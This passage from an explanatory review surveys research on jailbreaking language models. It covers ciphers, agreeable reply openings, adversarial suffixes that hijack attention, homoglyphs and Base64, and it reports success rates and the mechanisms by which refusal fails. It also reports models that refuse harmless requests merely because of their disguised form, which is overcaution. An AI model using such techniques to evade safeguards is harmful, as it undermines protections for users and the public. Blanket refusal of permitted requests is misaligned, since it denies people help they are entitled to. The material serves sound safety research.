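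The team trained the probe on the original model and then tested it on text in five ciphers, including one that wrote characters as ASCII numbers and one that swapped neighbouring letters. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random harmful exchange above a random harmless one. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Text | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 99.90% |
| Ciphers, before the model learned them | About 60% |
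| Ciphers, after the model learned them | Up to 98.85% |

The probe stayed the same throughout. Once the model could decode a cipher, its activations carried nearly the same harm signal as they did for plain text. The probe scored low before that, so it is unlikely to have relied on superficial clues such as length, which would have been available all along.

A strong harm signal does not mean the model would refuse. He and colleagues taught the ciphers through the kind of fine-tuning that attackers use to get around refusals. They also ran their probe on whole exchanges, including the assistant's replies, so some of the signal may have come from the reply rather than the request.

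*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* describes a similar contrast in an exploratory test on small models. The harm signal collapsed when the models couldn't decode Base64, Morse code or reversed text, but it survived role-play and changes of tense, which leave the request readable. Before testing three model sizes, the researchers predicted that this failure would shrink steadily as models grew. It did not, so scale alone may not fix the problem.

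### Refusal can fail after the prompt has ended

The same study mainly examines a jailbreak that leaves the prompt unchanged. Someone who controls the software starts the model's reply with a few words agreeing to the request, and the model continues from there. Because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, these words don't change the prompt's activations or any harm signal in them.

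Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every plain harmful prompt in the test but only 3 of 100 once its reply began agreeably. A harm probe, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.975 on the harmful prompts that the model now answered and 0.055 on harmless ones. The model therefore still recognised the harm but failed to refuse.

The timing also mattered. Adding a harm direction to the activations during the first half of a short stretch of the reply restored refusal on 42 percent of the prompts. Adding it during the second half restored refusal on only 6 percent, even at double the strength. A model can still switch to refusing during the first few words of its reply, but it soon becomes much less likely to do so.

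In a model with no safety training, blocking attention from the early reply to the agreeable opening reduced harmful content from 64 to 25 percent. That model had no refusal mechanism to restore, so the opening seems to work mainly through the ordinary tendency to continue a text the way it began. In the safety-trained version, the same intervention raised refusals from 3 to 24 percent.

The measurements in open models suggest the following places where refusal breaks down.

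| Kind of jailbreak | What seems to fail | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A cipher the model cannot read | Recovering the request | The harm signal is close to chance |
| A cipher the model can read | Refusing | The harm signal is nearly as strong as in plain text |
| A request hidden in code | Judging harm, perhaps because the request is still in pieces | Both signals are weak at the end of the prompt |
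| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | Judging harm | The harm signal is weak, though the refusal signal is active |
| Persuasion | Refusing, in most cases | Latent Guard detects the harm in prompts that succeeded |
| A persona or role-play | Refusing | The harm signal survives |
| Past tense | Refusing | The harm signal survives in small models |
| An agreeable opening | Refusing | The harm signal cannot change |
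| An adversarial suffix | Refusing | The suffix suppresses the refusal signal, apparently by drawing attention away from the request |

The table omits misspellings, random capitals and unusual token boundaries because none of these studies measured both signals for them. Biroli found that activations at the end of the prompt help predict which variants succeed. This result is equally consistent with a weaker judgement of harm and a weaker refusal.

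### What probes and directions can get wrong

These conclusions depend on the probes and directions measuring what researchers think they measure. Zhang, Xu and colleagues withdrew one of their own results for this reason in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026). They had calculated a harm direction from plain prompts and applied it to encoded versions of the same prompts. The direction separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly in all four models they tested, which suggested that the harm signal survived the encoding.

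The direction's high score came from similarities between individual prompts. When a model can read an encoded prompt, its activations are close to those for the plain version, so a direction calculated from the plain prompts can score well by matching each encoded prompt to its plain version. When the team tested the direction on prompts left out of the calculation, the AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.81. He and colleagues trained and tested their cipher probe on separate datasets, which protects against this error.

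Zhang and colleagues found other ways that probe results can mislead. Their harmful prompts were slightly longer than their harmless ones, and length alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.65. They also tried a probe on 15 encodings, and it passed a standard significance test on 14. Only two remained when they required the probe to do clearly better than it did on text the model couldn't decode. They did not establish whether encoding destroys the harm signal or leaves it intact but unused. The model needs more or better safety data in the first case, and a stronger link between the signal and its behaviour in the second.

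A direction can also reflect an unintended difference between two sets of prompts. One informal analysis of nine models compared commands with statements, such as an instruction to write a candle-making tutorial and a sentence about candles, and included matching pairs on dangerous subjects. Whether the text was a command affected its position along a "refusal" direction about eight times as much as whether it was harmful. That direction came from pairs of stock replies, such as "I can't" and "Of course", so the result isn't direct evidence against the direction that Arditi and colleagues found, but it shows why researchers need to match the wording of their prompts.

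The position at which the model's internal state is read can also affect the result. The last token of an instruction may be a full stop in one request and a noun in another, so a reading taken there could partly reflect the token itself. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* found a similar effect at the start of replies, where an innocent opening about a fun fact lowered the apparent harm signal even more than the jailbreak's opening did.

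The study also retracted a claim that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm. The claim had rested on a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between the harm and refusal directions, close to the figure that Zhao and colleagues reported for Llama 2. Harmless prompts with alarming words, which the model often refused, had made the two directions less similar. The reply-inversion experiment is better evidence that harm and refusal are distinct, because changing each direction had different effects.

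A single direction may not capture the whole decision to refuse either. With a weaker agreeable opening, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 of 70 harmful prompts and answered the other 29. The best single direction ranked a refused prompt above an answered one 73 percent of the time, while a probe that could use all the activations at one layer did so 85 percent of the time. Larger and smaller Qwen models showed the same pattern, but SmolLM2 did not.

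Different jailbreaks may also depend on different features of the prompt. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2025), Kirch, Weisser and colleagues collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods and trained probes on five open models to predict which attempts would succeed. When the training data included the jailbreak method, the probes' accuracy was above 80 percent for three models and at least 70 percent for the other two. Average accuracy on a method left out of training was typically below 70 percent, and many probes did worse than guessing.

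Kirch and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks exploit distinct features, many of them non-linear, so no single direction can represent them. They supported this by using the probes to alter activations. Changes guided by non-linear probes affected whether models complied more strongly and reliably than changes guided by linear ones.

The probes may also have transferred poorly because some methods succeeded far more often than others. A probe could then predict success partly by identifying the method, which wouldn't help with a method missing from its training data. Either way, the result is a problem for any defence that relies on all jailbreaks leaving the same trace. It fits better with the findings of Chua and colleagues, whose three attacks each affected the harm and refusal signals differently.

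Chance in pretraining also matters. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 75 small models, each with 1 billion parameters. The models came from 25 mixtures of pretraining data, with three runs per mixture that differed only in random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. They repeated the safety training with a second seed, making 150 models, and collected 20 replies from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

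They then correlated each prompt's success rates on two models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same prompts worked on both to the same degree.

| What differed between the two models | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the seed for safety training | 0.984 |
| The pretraining run, with the same data | 0.811 |
| The pretraining run and the data | 0.779 |

Of 91 jailbreak templates, the most effective was the same in 67 percent of model pairs that differed only in their safety-training seed, but in 27 percent of pairs that differed in their pretraining seed. Larger models may vary less. Most studies of activations examine a single released version of each model, so a jailbreak could disrupt the refusal process at a different point in another model trained on the same text.

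## Appended strings that mean nothing to a person

An adversarial suffix is a string, found by automated search, that a user adds to the end of a request to make a model answer it when it would otherwise refuse. Suppose a contestant in the pub quiz asks the helper in plain English for the final answer, then adds twenty word fragments and punctuation marks in no apparent order. The helper would understand the question, puzzle over the rest and refuse. Unlike a cipher, the added text hides no message, and the request stays readable.

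Zou, Wang and colleagues made such strings widely known in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They searched for strings that made a model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. They ran the search on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small open models, then tried the strings on commercial models that had not been used in the search. The table gives success rates on 388 harmful requests.

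| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 2% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Instruction to begin "Sure, here's" | 6% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One suffix | 47% | 29% | 38% | 2% | 36% |
| Any of four suffixes | 87% | 47% | 48% | 2% | 66% |

Telling a model to begin by agreeing seldom worked, so the suffixes did something that the plain instruction did not. The PaLM 2 figures are inflated because the team collected eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful. Joining three suffixes together worked less well on GPT-4 than using a single one. With the combined suffix, GPT-4 more often failed to understand the input and asked for clarification.

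Developers soon updated their chatbots to resist the published strings, as Science News reported, but people can still search for new ones. It is much less clear how well the leading models of 2025 and 2026 would resist new suffixes, because the most detailed studies use small open models from 2023 and 2024. One clue is Zhu and colleagues' 2026 test, in which a string found by automated search often got past Anthropic's guard classifier, but the test did not measure the models' own refusals.

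### How a suffix crowds out the request

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. The search for each suffix had used a single harmful request, but they tested every suffix on 741 requests, for a total of almost 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes worked on more than 2 percent of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60 percent.

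Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so a suffix cannot change the activations on the request before it. It can only affect what the model computes afterwards, and only through attention.

The researchers blocked this attention one route at a time in 1,000 successful jailbreaks. When they stopped the template tokens after the user's text from attending to the suffix, the jailbreaks consistently failed. Blocking other routes, such as the one from the suffix to the opening words of the reply, made them fail only occasionally.

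The suffix does more than make the model begin its reply agreeably. The team wrote an agreeable opening into the reply themselves and again blocked the route to the template tokens. Even with this opening in place, the block stopped more than 60 percent of the jailbreaks for most suffixes.

They also took 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in each pair contained the same harmful request, but only one had succeeded. They copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attempts then succeeded, although their text had not changed.

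To measure how much each part of a prompt contributes at this point, the team defined a dominance score. At every layer, attention adds a vector Y to the last template token. Y is a sum of contributions from individual tokens, and Yₛ is the part that comes from the suffix:

dominance of the suffix = (Yₛ · Y) ÷ (Y · Y)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose Y is (4, 2), of which (3, 1) comes from the suffix and (1, 1) from the request. The suffix's dominance score is (3 × 4 + 1 × 2) ÷ (4 × 4 + 2 × 2) = 0.7, and the request's is 0.3. The scores for all parts of a prompt add up to 1.

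In one example, the request's influence began to fade after layer 7 of the model's 26, and the suffix dominated after layer 15. The team calls this hijacking. Over 30 requests, adversarial suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other endings. Those other endings included random characters, ordinary sentences, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak that demanded cooperation.

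Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to hijack more strongly. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was a moderate 0.55 at layer 20. The relationship also appeared among refused prompts alone, so strong hijacking is not just a by-product of success.

Arditi and colleagues had found a similar shift when they tested one suffix on Qwen 1.8B. They examined the eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction. These heads normally draw mainly on the request, but with the suffix present they drew on the suffix instead. The signal along that direction fell to about the level that a harmless request produces, whereas random suffixes of the same length left it high.

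Arditi and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study in which suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. The two results are compatible if harm and refusal are separate signals, as the reply-inversion experiment suggests. The model may still represent the request as harmful, but the tokens that prepare the reply may use too little of that information to trigger a refusal.

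If suffixes work by dominating attention, weakening the strongest attention links should reduce their effect. Ben-Tov and colleagues cut the strongest 1 percent of links from the user's text to the template tokens to a tenth of their strength. They did this for every prompt, so the method doesn't have to detect a suffix first. The table shows jailbreak success and two measures of ordinary ability: MMLU, which tests academic knowledge, and AlpacaEval, which rates replies to everyday instructions.

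| Model | Jailbreak success | MMLU | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60% → 9% | 56.7% → 55.7% | 65.6% → 63.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60% → 16% | 57.5% → 56.9% | 35.2% → 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 24% | 67.3% → 66.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% |

Attack success fell by more than half on all three models, with little downside. However, the suffixes came from searches on undefended models, and an attacker who knew about the defence could search for strings that get past it.

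### Flaws and unseen features

These experiments show where a suffix acts, but not why those particular tokens have so much influence. The tokens may be noise that happens to exploit a flaw in the model's processing. Or they may contain patterns that people don't notice, but that the model learned because they help it predict real text. According to Science News, the model could be picking up correlations between bits of text from obscure parts of the internet. Matt Fredrikson, a co-author of the 2023 study, told the magazine that the behaviour is "surprising and inexplicable to us, because we're not aware of those correlations".

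The two explanations lead to different expectations:

| Test | If suffixes exploit a flaw | If suffixes carry features |
|---|---|---|
| Trying them on separately trained models | They seldom work, unless the models share the flaw | They often work, because the models learned similar patterns |
| Training a model on such material | It learns nothing useful for ordinary inputs | It learns something useful for ordinary inputs |
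| Suppressing their effect | Ordinary performance hardly changes | Ordinary performance may suffer, because it uses the same features |

The idea of predictive features that people don't perceive comes from work on images. A program can alter a photograph of a dog so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet an image classifier calls it a cat. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that such changes alter real patterns in the data. For a choice between two classes, let y be the correct label, +1 or −1, and let f(x) be the value of a feature in image x. They distinguish two properties:

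useful: the average of y × f(x) is above zero

robust: the average stays above zero even after the most damaging small change to each image

A useful but non-robust feature helps a classifier label ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it with a change too small for a person to see.

To test whether such features exist, the team used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training image slightly so that a standard classifier put it in a chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the images simply looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats. The team trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

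The new classifier got 63.3 percent right when the team had chosen the classes at random, and 43.7 percent when every image of one class received the same wrong label, such as "cat" for every dog. Guessing would give 10 percent. In the second version, the visible content of the images pointed to the wrong answers, so the classifier must have learned the right ones from the tiny changes.

This also helps explain why attacks on one image classifier often work on another. The types of classifier that learned most from the mislabelled images were also the most vulnerable to attacks made for the original classifier. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, a 2020 philosophy paper, discusses whether people would use such patterns in their own categories if they could recognise them.

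Ilyas and colleagues accept that models also have plain flaws. They cite image attacks that do not transfer between models and that a new classifier cannot learn from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for attacks that exploit blind spots in one particular set of model weights.

### Garbled text that models can use

Some garbled text does carry meaning for language models. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for strings that would produce the same replies as a plain prompt. This is what they found for "Name two ways to aerate soil":

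> Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno

It looks like noise at first, but it contains "aerate soil" and "ways", and *két* is Hungarian for "two". To measure how closely such a string matches the plain prompt, the team took replies to the plain prompt and calculated how much less probable the string made them:

distance = average of [log P(reply | plain prompt) − log P(reply | garbled prompt)]

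This string had a distance of 3.7, where 0 would be a perfect match. GPT-4 guessed from the replies that the plain prompt was "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" That guess scored 19.4, perhaps because it left out the "two ways".

The team found 100 garbled prompts using Vicuna 7B and tried them on other models. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the top mark to 75 replies from Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 itself and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. The searches for these prompts started from GPT-4's guesses, which may explain some of the readable words in them.

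*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could answer plain questions about garbled passages. Some passages described invented things, so a model could not answer from memory, and others set simple maths problems. The table gives average accuracy for five models, including GPT-4o, that the team had not used in the search.

| Passage | Invented facts | Maths problems |
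|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98% | 88% |
| Found by search | 80% | 54% |
| Words shuffled, symbols added | 54% | 27% |

The strings found by search worked much better than shuffled words, so the models were not just responding to keywords in any order. But the strings contained many of the original words, and results were much worse when the search excluded those words.

In a training experiment similar to the one on images, the same team trained models on garbled versions of 1,000 instructions, paired with normal answers. In head-to-head comparisons, these models did about as well as models trained on the plain instructions. But a model can learn a good deal from the answers alone. On MixEval, a broad benchmark, Gemma 2 9B scored 60.5 percent after training on either plain or garbled instructions, and 58.2 percent when the instructions were blank. The garbled instructions made a clearer difference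 for Llama 3 70B, which scored 74.8 percent with them and 63.1 percent with blank ones.

Garbled prompts may mix meaningful tokens with noise. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, studied 208 ten-token strings that made Pythia 6.9B, an open model without chat training, produce a particular continuation. They could delete roughly 20 percent of the tokens without changing the output. Some of the remaining tokens were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace. Others were keywords that only a few tokens could replace, often related ones such as "Iran" for "Tehran".

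The last token mattered most and usually led naturally into the continuation. One string that produced "attack the body's own tissues" contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ended in "they". *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) similarly argues that some image patterns look meaningless by themselves but are closely tied to patterns people recognise.

### Which explanation fits jailbreak suffixes

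The work on garbled text shows that a string can look like noise and still carry meaning, but jailbreak suffixes come from a different kind of search. Melamed, Duan and their colleagues searched for strings that preserved the content of a plain text. A jailbreak search selects suffixes that make the model more likely to agree to a request. The request is already in plain words, so the suffix has no content to preserve.

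The best evidence that suffixes carry features is that suffixes found on one model can also work on others. Nicholas Carlini, another co-author of the 2023 study, suggested that they transfer because models are "all training on large chunks of the internet". Zou and colleagues also noted that Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, which might explain why suffixes found using Vicuna worked so well on GPT-3.5. But suffixes could also transfer because chat models share a flaw, since developers use similar methods to train them to refuse.

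Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied what predicts whether a suffix made for one harmful request will work on others. They generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models, using 100 harmful requests, and tried each suffix on the other 99. In three of the models, the strongest predictor of success was how far the suffix pushed the activations away from the refusal direction. Similarity between the new request and the original one explained less than 5 percent of the variation, so a suffix's effect seems to depend little on the topic of the request.

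Suffixes from Llama 3.2 also worked on Qwen 2.5 more often than the reverse. Shared features can't by themselves explain this, because the overlap between two models is the same in both directions. Ball and colleagues describe Llama 3.2 as the better aligned of the two, so a suffix strong enough to overcome its refusals may easily overcome Qwen's.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested a defence that weakens a few extreme attention links. It removed most of the suffixes' effect and hardly changed ordinary performance, which gives some support to the idea of a flaw. This evidence is not decisive, because a learned feature could also attract abnormal attention when a search selects for it. A closer equivalent of the image experiment would be to train a new model on suffixes paired with agreeable replies, then check whether it had learned anything useful for ordinary text.

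## Whether refusal follows the request or its appearance

A model that refuses a harmful request written in Morse code may have understood what the request asks for. But it may also refuse every message in Morse code, including a harmless question such as when a bar closes, or it may be unable to read Morse code at all. A study that tests only disguised harmful requests can't distinguish between these explanations.

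A low rate of harmful answers is just as ambiguous. Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, sent 50 harmful requests through several ciphers and checked whether each model could decode them. GPT-4o decoded every request in Base64 and gave unsafe answers to 10 percent. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave unsafe answers to only 2 percent of the requests in ROT13, but it couldn't decode any of them.

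### The harm gap

To find out whether refusals depend on what a request asks for, researchers need to send harmless requests in the same disguise. Few do. Zhang and colleagues checked eleven papers on disguised requests for *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, the September 2026 paper in which they also withdrew a probe result, and only one reported how often models refused harmless text in disguise. They propose measuring the harm gap:

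harm gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests in the same form

The gap is 1 for a model that refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one, and 0 for a model that refuses both kinds equally often, such as one that refuses everything or nothing.

The team used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and their 100 harmless counterparts on the same themes. For example, JailbreakBench pairs a request for a guide to cheating in online exams with a request for a guide to getting an edge in them. The team gave each request to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, once in plain text and once with Cyrillic look-alikes in place of 21 Latin characters.

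| Model | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: harmless refused | Plain: gap | Homoglyphs: harmful refused | Homoglyphs: harmless refused | Homoglyphs: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 0.82 | 99% | 99% | 0.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 0.81 | 91% | 30% | 0.61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 0.79 | 93% | 48% | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 0.37 | 91% | 63% | 0.28 |

On harmful requests alone, all four models resist homoglyphs well, and Llama does best. But Llama refused harmless requests in homoglyphs just as often, so its refusals no longer depended on the request. Qwen kept three quarters of the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. Mistral refused far more harmful requests in homoglyphs than in plain text, but its refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 1 to 63 percent, so the change was not a large gain in safety.

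Refusing all homoglyph text may be a reasonable policy, since few people write that way for honest reasons, and Zhang and colleagues take no position on it. They argue that the usual measure gives nearly the same score to a model that refuses all such text and a model that still judges the request.

When asked to decode homoglyphs, the models recovered 88 to 98 percent of the harmful requests. They did about as well on the harmless ones, except for Tülu, which recovered 78 percent. A simple inability to decode therefore doesn't explain Llama's lost gap.

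In the table, "refused" also covers replies that only repeated the prompt or had nothing to do with it, because the judge, GPT-5 mini, counted those as refusals. When two other AI models relabelled a sample of replies, they put roughly half to two thirds of the judge's refusals in those categories. For homoglyphs, leaving out the replies that repeated the prompt barely changed the gaps, but the irrelevant replies were still included.

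### The template and the letters

Tests of encoded requests usually put the encoded text in a template that first names the encoding. Zhang and colleagues also put unencoded requests in the template, to separate the effect of naming the encoding from the effect of altering the letters. The table gives the harm gaps from this new run, which differ slightly from the earlier ones.

| Model | Plain text | Plain text in the template | Homoglyphs in the template |
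|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.83 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

Llama lost most of its gap when the prompt template claimed that the text was encoded, even though the letters were unchanged and the text was still readable. Its refusals of harmless requests rose from 10 to 83 percent. Its safety training may have included encoded attacks with similar introductions, but the experiment can't show that. The template had little effect on Qwen, but altering the letters cut its gap from 0.80 to 0.55. Mistral's middle figure is unreliable because 38 percent of its replies in that condition quoted the request, and the team couldn't tell which of those replies only quoted it.

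A model may also refuse plain text because of how the text looks. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports that a Qwen model refused 59 percent of harmless requests that sounded alarming and 8 percent of ordinary ones. A probe of the model's activations, which scored harm from 0 to 1, gave the alarming but harmless requests an average of 0.23, against 0.98 for harmful ones. The model therefore refused many requests that the probe rated as fairly harmless.

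Zhang and colleagues then tried a second encoding, the bold letters that Unicode provides for mathematical formulas, in which "Many hands" becomes "𝐌𝐚𝐧𝐲 𝐡𝐚𝐧𝐝𝐬". The results differed from those for homoglyphs:

- Llama refused 59 percent of harmful requests and 41 percent of harmless ones, a gap of 0.18.
- Qwen refused 86 and 9 percent, a gap of 0.77, which is close to its plain-text result.
- Tülu refused 44 and 6 percent, a gap of 0.38.
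- Mistral couldn't read the letters, and the judge counted all 200 of its replies as refusals.

Llama let through many more harmful requests in bold letters than in homoglyphs, but it was slightly better at telling the bold ones from harmless requests. The complete loss of the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests on homoglyphs therefore should not be generalised beyond that model and encoding. The team tested seven encodings, but only these two gave usable results on more than one model. None of the four models could read Base64, for example.

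### What post-training changed

The four models differ in too many ways to show what makes the gap small or large. Tülu 3 allows a cleaner comparison because its developers released a version of the model after each of three stages of post-training: example conversations, pairs of better and worse replies, and rewards for answers a program can check.

| | After examples | After paired replies | After rewards |
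|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: harmful refused | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Plain: harmless refused | 45% | 17% | 16% |
| Plain: gap | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Homoglyphs: harmful refused | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| Homoglyphs: harmless refused | 79% | 61% | 48% |
| Homoglyphs: gap | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Shortfall (plain gap − homoglyph gap) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

Tülu 3's post-training data includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to discourage over-refusal. The later stages reduced over-refusal in both plain text and homoglyphs. From the first stage to the last, the gap grew by 0.25 in plain text and 0.26 in homoglyphs. What the model learned about harmless requests therefore carried over to homoglyphs, but the shortfall that homoglyphs caused stayed about the same.

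A benchmark with only harmful requests would have missed the improvement, because refusals of harmful homoglyph requests went from 99 to 94 percent, a change small enough to be chance. Tests of the stages in plain text showed that post-training mostly made the model refuse fewer harmless requests of every kind. Before running them, Zhang and colleagues had seen refusals of harmless encoded requests fall and mistakenly concluded that post-training was repairing the encoding problem.

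### Replies to requests that nobody made

A model that doesn't understand a request may answer a different one. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, October 2026) counted such replies separately. Maddula put 300 harmful requests into seven forms, sent them to five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and sorted the 10,500 replies into four outcomes. The table covers six of the forms. The fourth outcome, "indeterminate", covers replies too empty or garbled to classify and makes up the small remainder.

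| Form | Harmful compliance | Safe response | Comprehension failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.9% | 76.9% | 0.3% |
| Emojis added | 20.3% | 79.6% | 0.1% |
| Invisible characters added | 17.2% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Homoglyphs | 16.9% | 76.3% | 6.3% |
| Leetspeak | 2.4% | 60.4% | 36.5% |
| Base64 | 0.13% | 32.9% | 65.6% |

The share of safe responses fell by more than half when requests were encoded in Base64, even though the models appeared almost perfectly safe by the usual measure. Maddula tracked the 343 cases in which a model had complied with a plain harmful request. When the same requests were in Base64, the models failed to understand 299 of them and responded safely to only 34. Most of the 343 cases came from Mistral 7B, which complied with 91 percent of the plain requests. In Base64, it complied with none and failed to understand 97 percent.

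Some models wrote that they had decoded the message, then answered a request it did not contain. Mistral responded to a request about breaking into a Wi-Fi network with instructions for folding a paper aeroplane, and to a request for ransomware with the opening lines of *Hamlet*. Gemma 3 4B answered a question about making chemicals with plans for a pineapple-themed birthday party. Mistral also treated "573p-by-573p", which is "step-by-step" in leetspeak, as the dimensions of an image. A judge that checks only for harm would mark all of these replies as safe.

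Maddula's four outcomes don't separate considered refusals from blanket ones, because any short refusal counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B gave safe responses to roughly 73 percent of the Base64 requests, although Zhang and colleagues and Handa and colleagues both found that it couldn't decode Base64. Many of its refusals were probably reactions to the format. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of assistants that also handle images and sound, uses the term "reflexive refusal" for refusing a harmful request without understanding it. Maddula included no harmless requests, so the study can't show how many refusals were reflexive, or whether the models misread all encoded text or harmful text in particular.

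The percentages are uncertain too. A human annotator checked 29 of the responses labelled as comprehension failures on leetspeak, Base64 and a mixture of disguises. The annotator agreed with that label for 19, called 6 safe and 2 harmful, and couldn't classify the other 2. The true rate of comprehension failure on Base64 may therefore be below 65.6 percent, and the rate of harmful compliance above 0.13 percent. Maddula also ran compressed versions of the models and told three of them to keep replies to 75 words, which may have hurt their performance.

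### Models that can read a request but don't

A model can fail to understand a request that it is capable of understanding. Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, tested ten open models with up to 27 billion parameters on three rewrites: Arabic in the Latin letters and digits that people use online (Arabizi), Hindi in a standard Latin transcription called ITRANS, and English in leetspeak. On average, the models refused 93 percent of harmful requests in Arabic script and 25 percent in Arabizi. Most of the requests that they no longer refused got off-topic replies, which made up 64 percent of the responses to Arabizi.

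Jailbreak prompts in Arabizi succeeded 75 percent of the time when every reply other than a refusal counted as a success, but less than 1 percent of the time when only specific, usable harmful content counted. A model that misunderstands prompts can look much more dangerous or much safer than it is.

Bin Safi then tested whether the models could recover the meaning. Bin Safi gave each model a rewritten request with four similar candidate meanings and recorded which one it assigned the highest probability, so the model could not refuse. Qwen3-4B chose correctly 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Yet it refused only 5 percent of harmful requests in Arabizi, and nearly all its other replies were off topic or unusable. The model could work out the meaning when that was the task, but seldom did so in an ordinary reply.

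When Bin Safi had models convert the request to its usual script and then answer the converted version, refusals rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and rewrite. Gemma 3 4B's refusals of ITRANS requests rose from 34 to 86 percent. Llama 3.2 3B decoded leetspeak badly, and its refusals fell from 74 to 42 percent. So most of these small models had failed to refuse because they hadn't decoded the request, and more refusal examples in Arabizi might not have helped much. The result also weakens Zhang and colleagues' check on homoglyphs, because a model that can decode a request when told to may not have done so before replying.

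Similar failures occur when a model has to read or write in a language it handles poorly. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) describes an audit of 200 Chinese and Hindi answers that a judge had marked as not harmful. Only 40 percent were genuine refusals. In 51.5 percent, the model objected to the language or failed to produce a usable answer.

### Larger models

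There is much less evidence on whether larger models refuse harmless text because of its form. Handa and colleagues rewrote their 50 harmful requests to be harmless but keep the alarming words, for example by asking how to neutralise a poison instead of how to use one. They encoded these in five ciphers and sent them to models including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which wrongly treated at most 16 percent as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues report that the figure reached 40 percent for gpt-oss-20b on one cipher in a later version of the study. Both figures cover only harmless requests, and calculating a harm gap would also require the refusal rate on harmful requests in the same cipher.

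Translating a request can make a model refuse less often without making it give more harmful answers. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models in English and seven African languages, and labelled replies that neither refused nor complied as "deflected". Gemini 3.1 Pro gave harmful answers about 2 percent of the time both in English and across six of the African languages. But its refusals fell from 76 percent in English to 54 percent in those six languages, while deflections rose from 22 to 44 percent. The rate of harmful answers alone would not show this difference.

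The team also translated JailbreakBench's harmless requests. Subtracting the refusal rates on these from the rates on the harmful ones gives the following harm gaps:

| Model | English | Average of six African languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Grok 3 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.46 | 0.34 |
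| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.57 | 0.28 |

The gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests held steady or grew for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3, and shrank for the other five models. Those five refused fewer harmful requests in the African languages, and none of them refused more harmless ones. Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern with homoglyphs. The African-language results give no sign that the models refuse requests because the language is unfamiliar.

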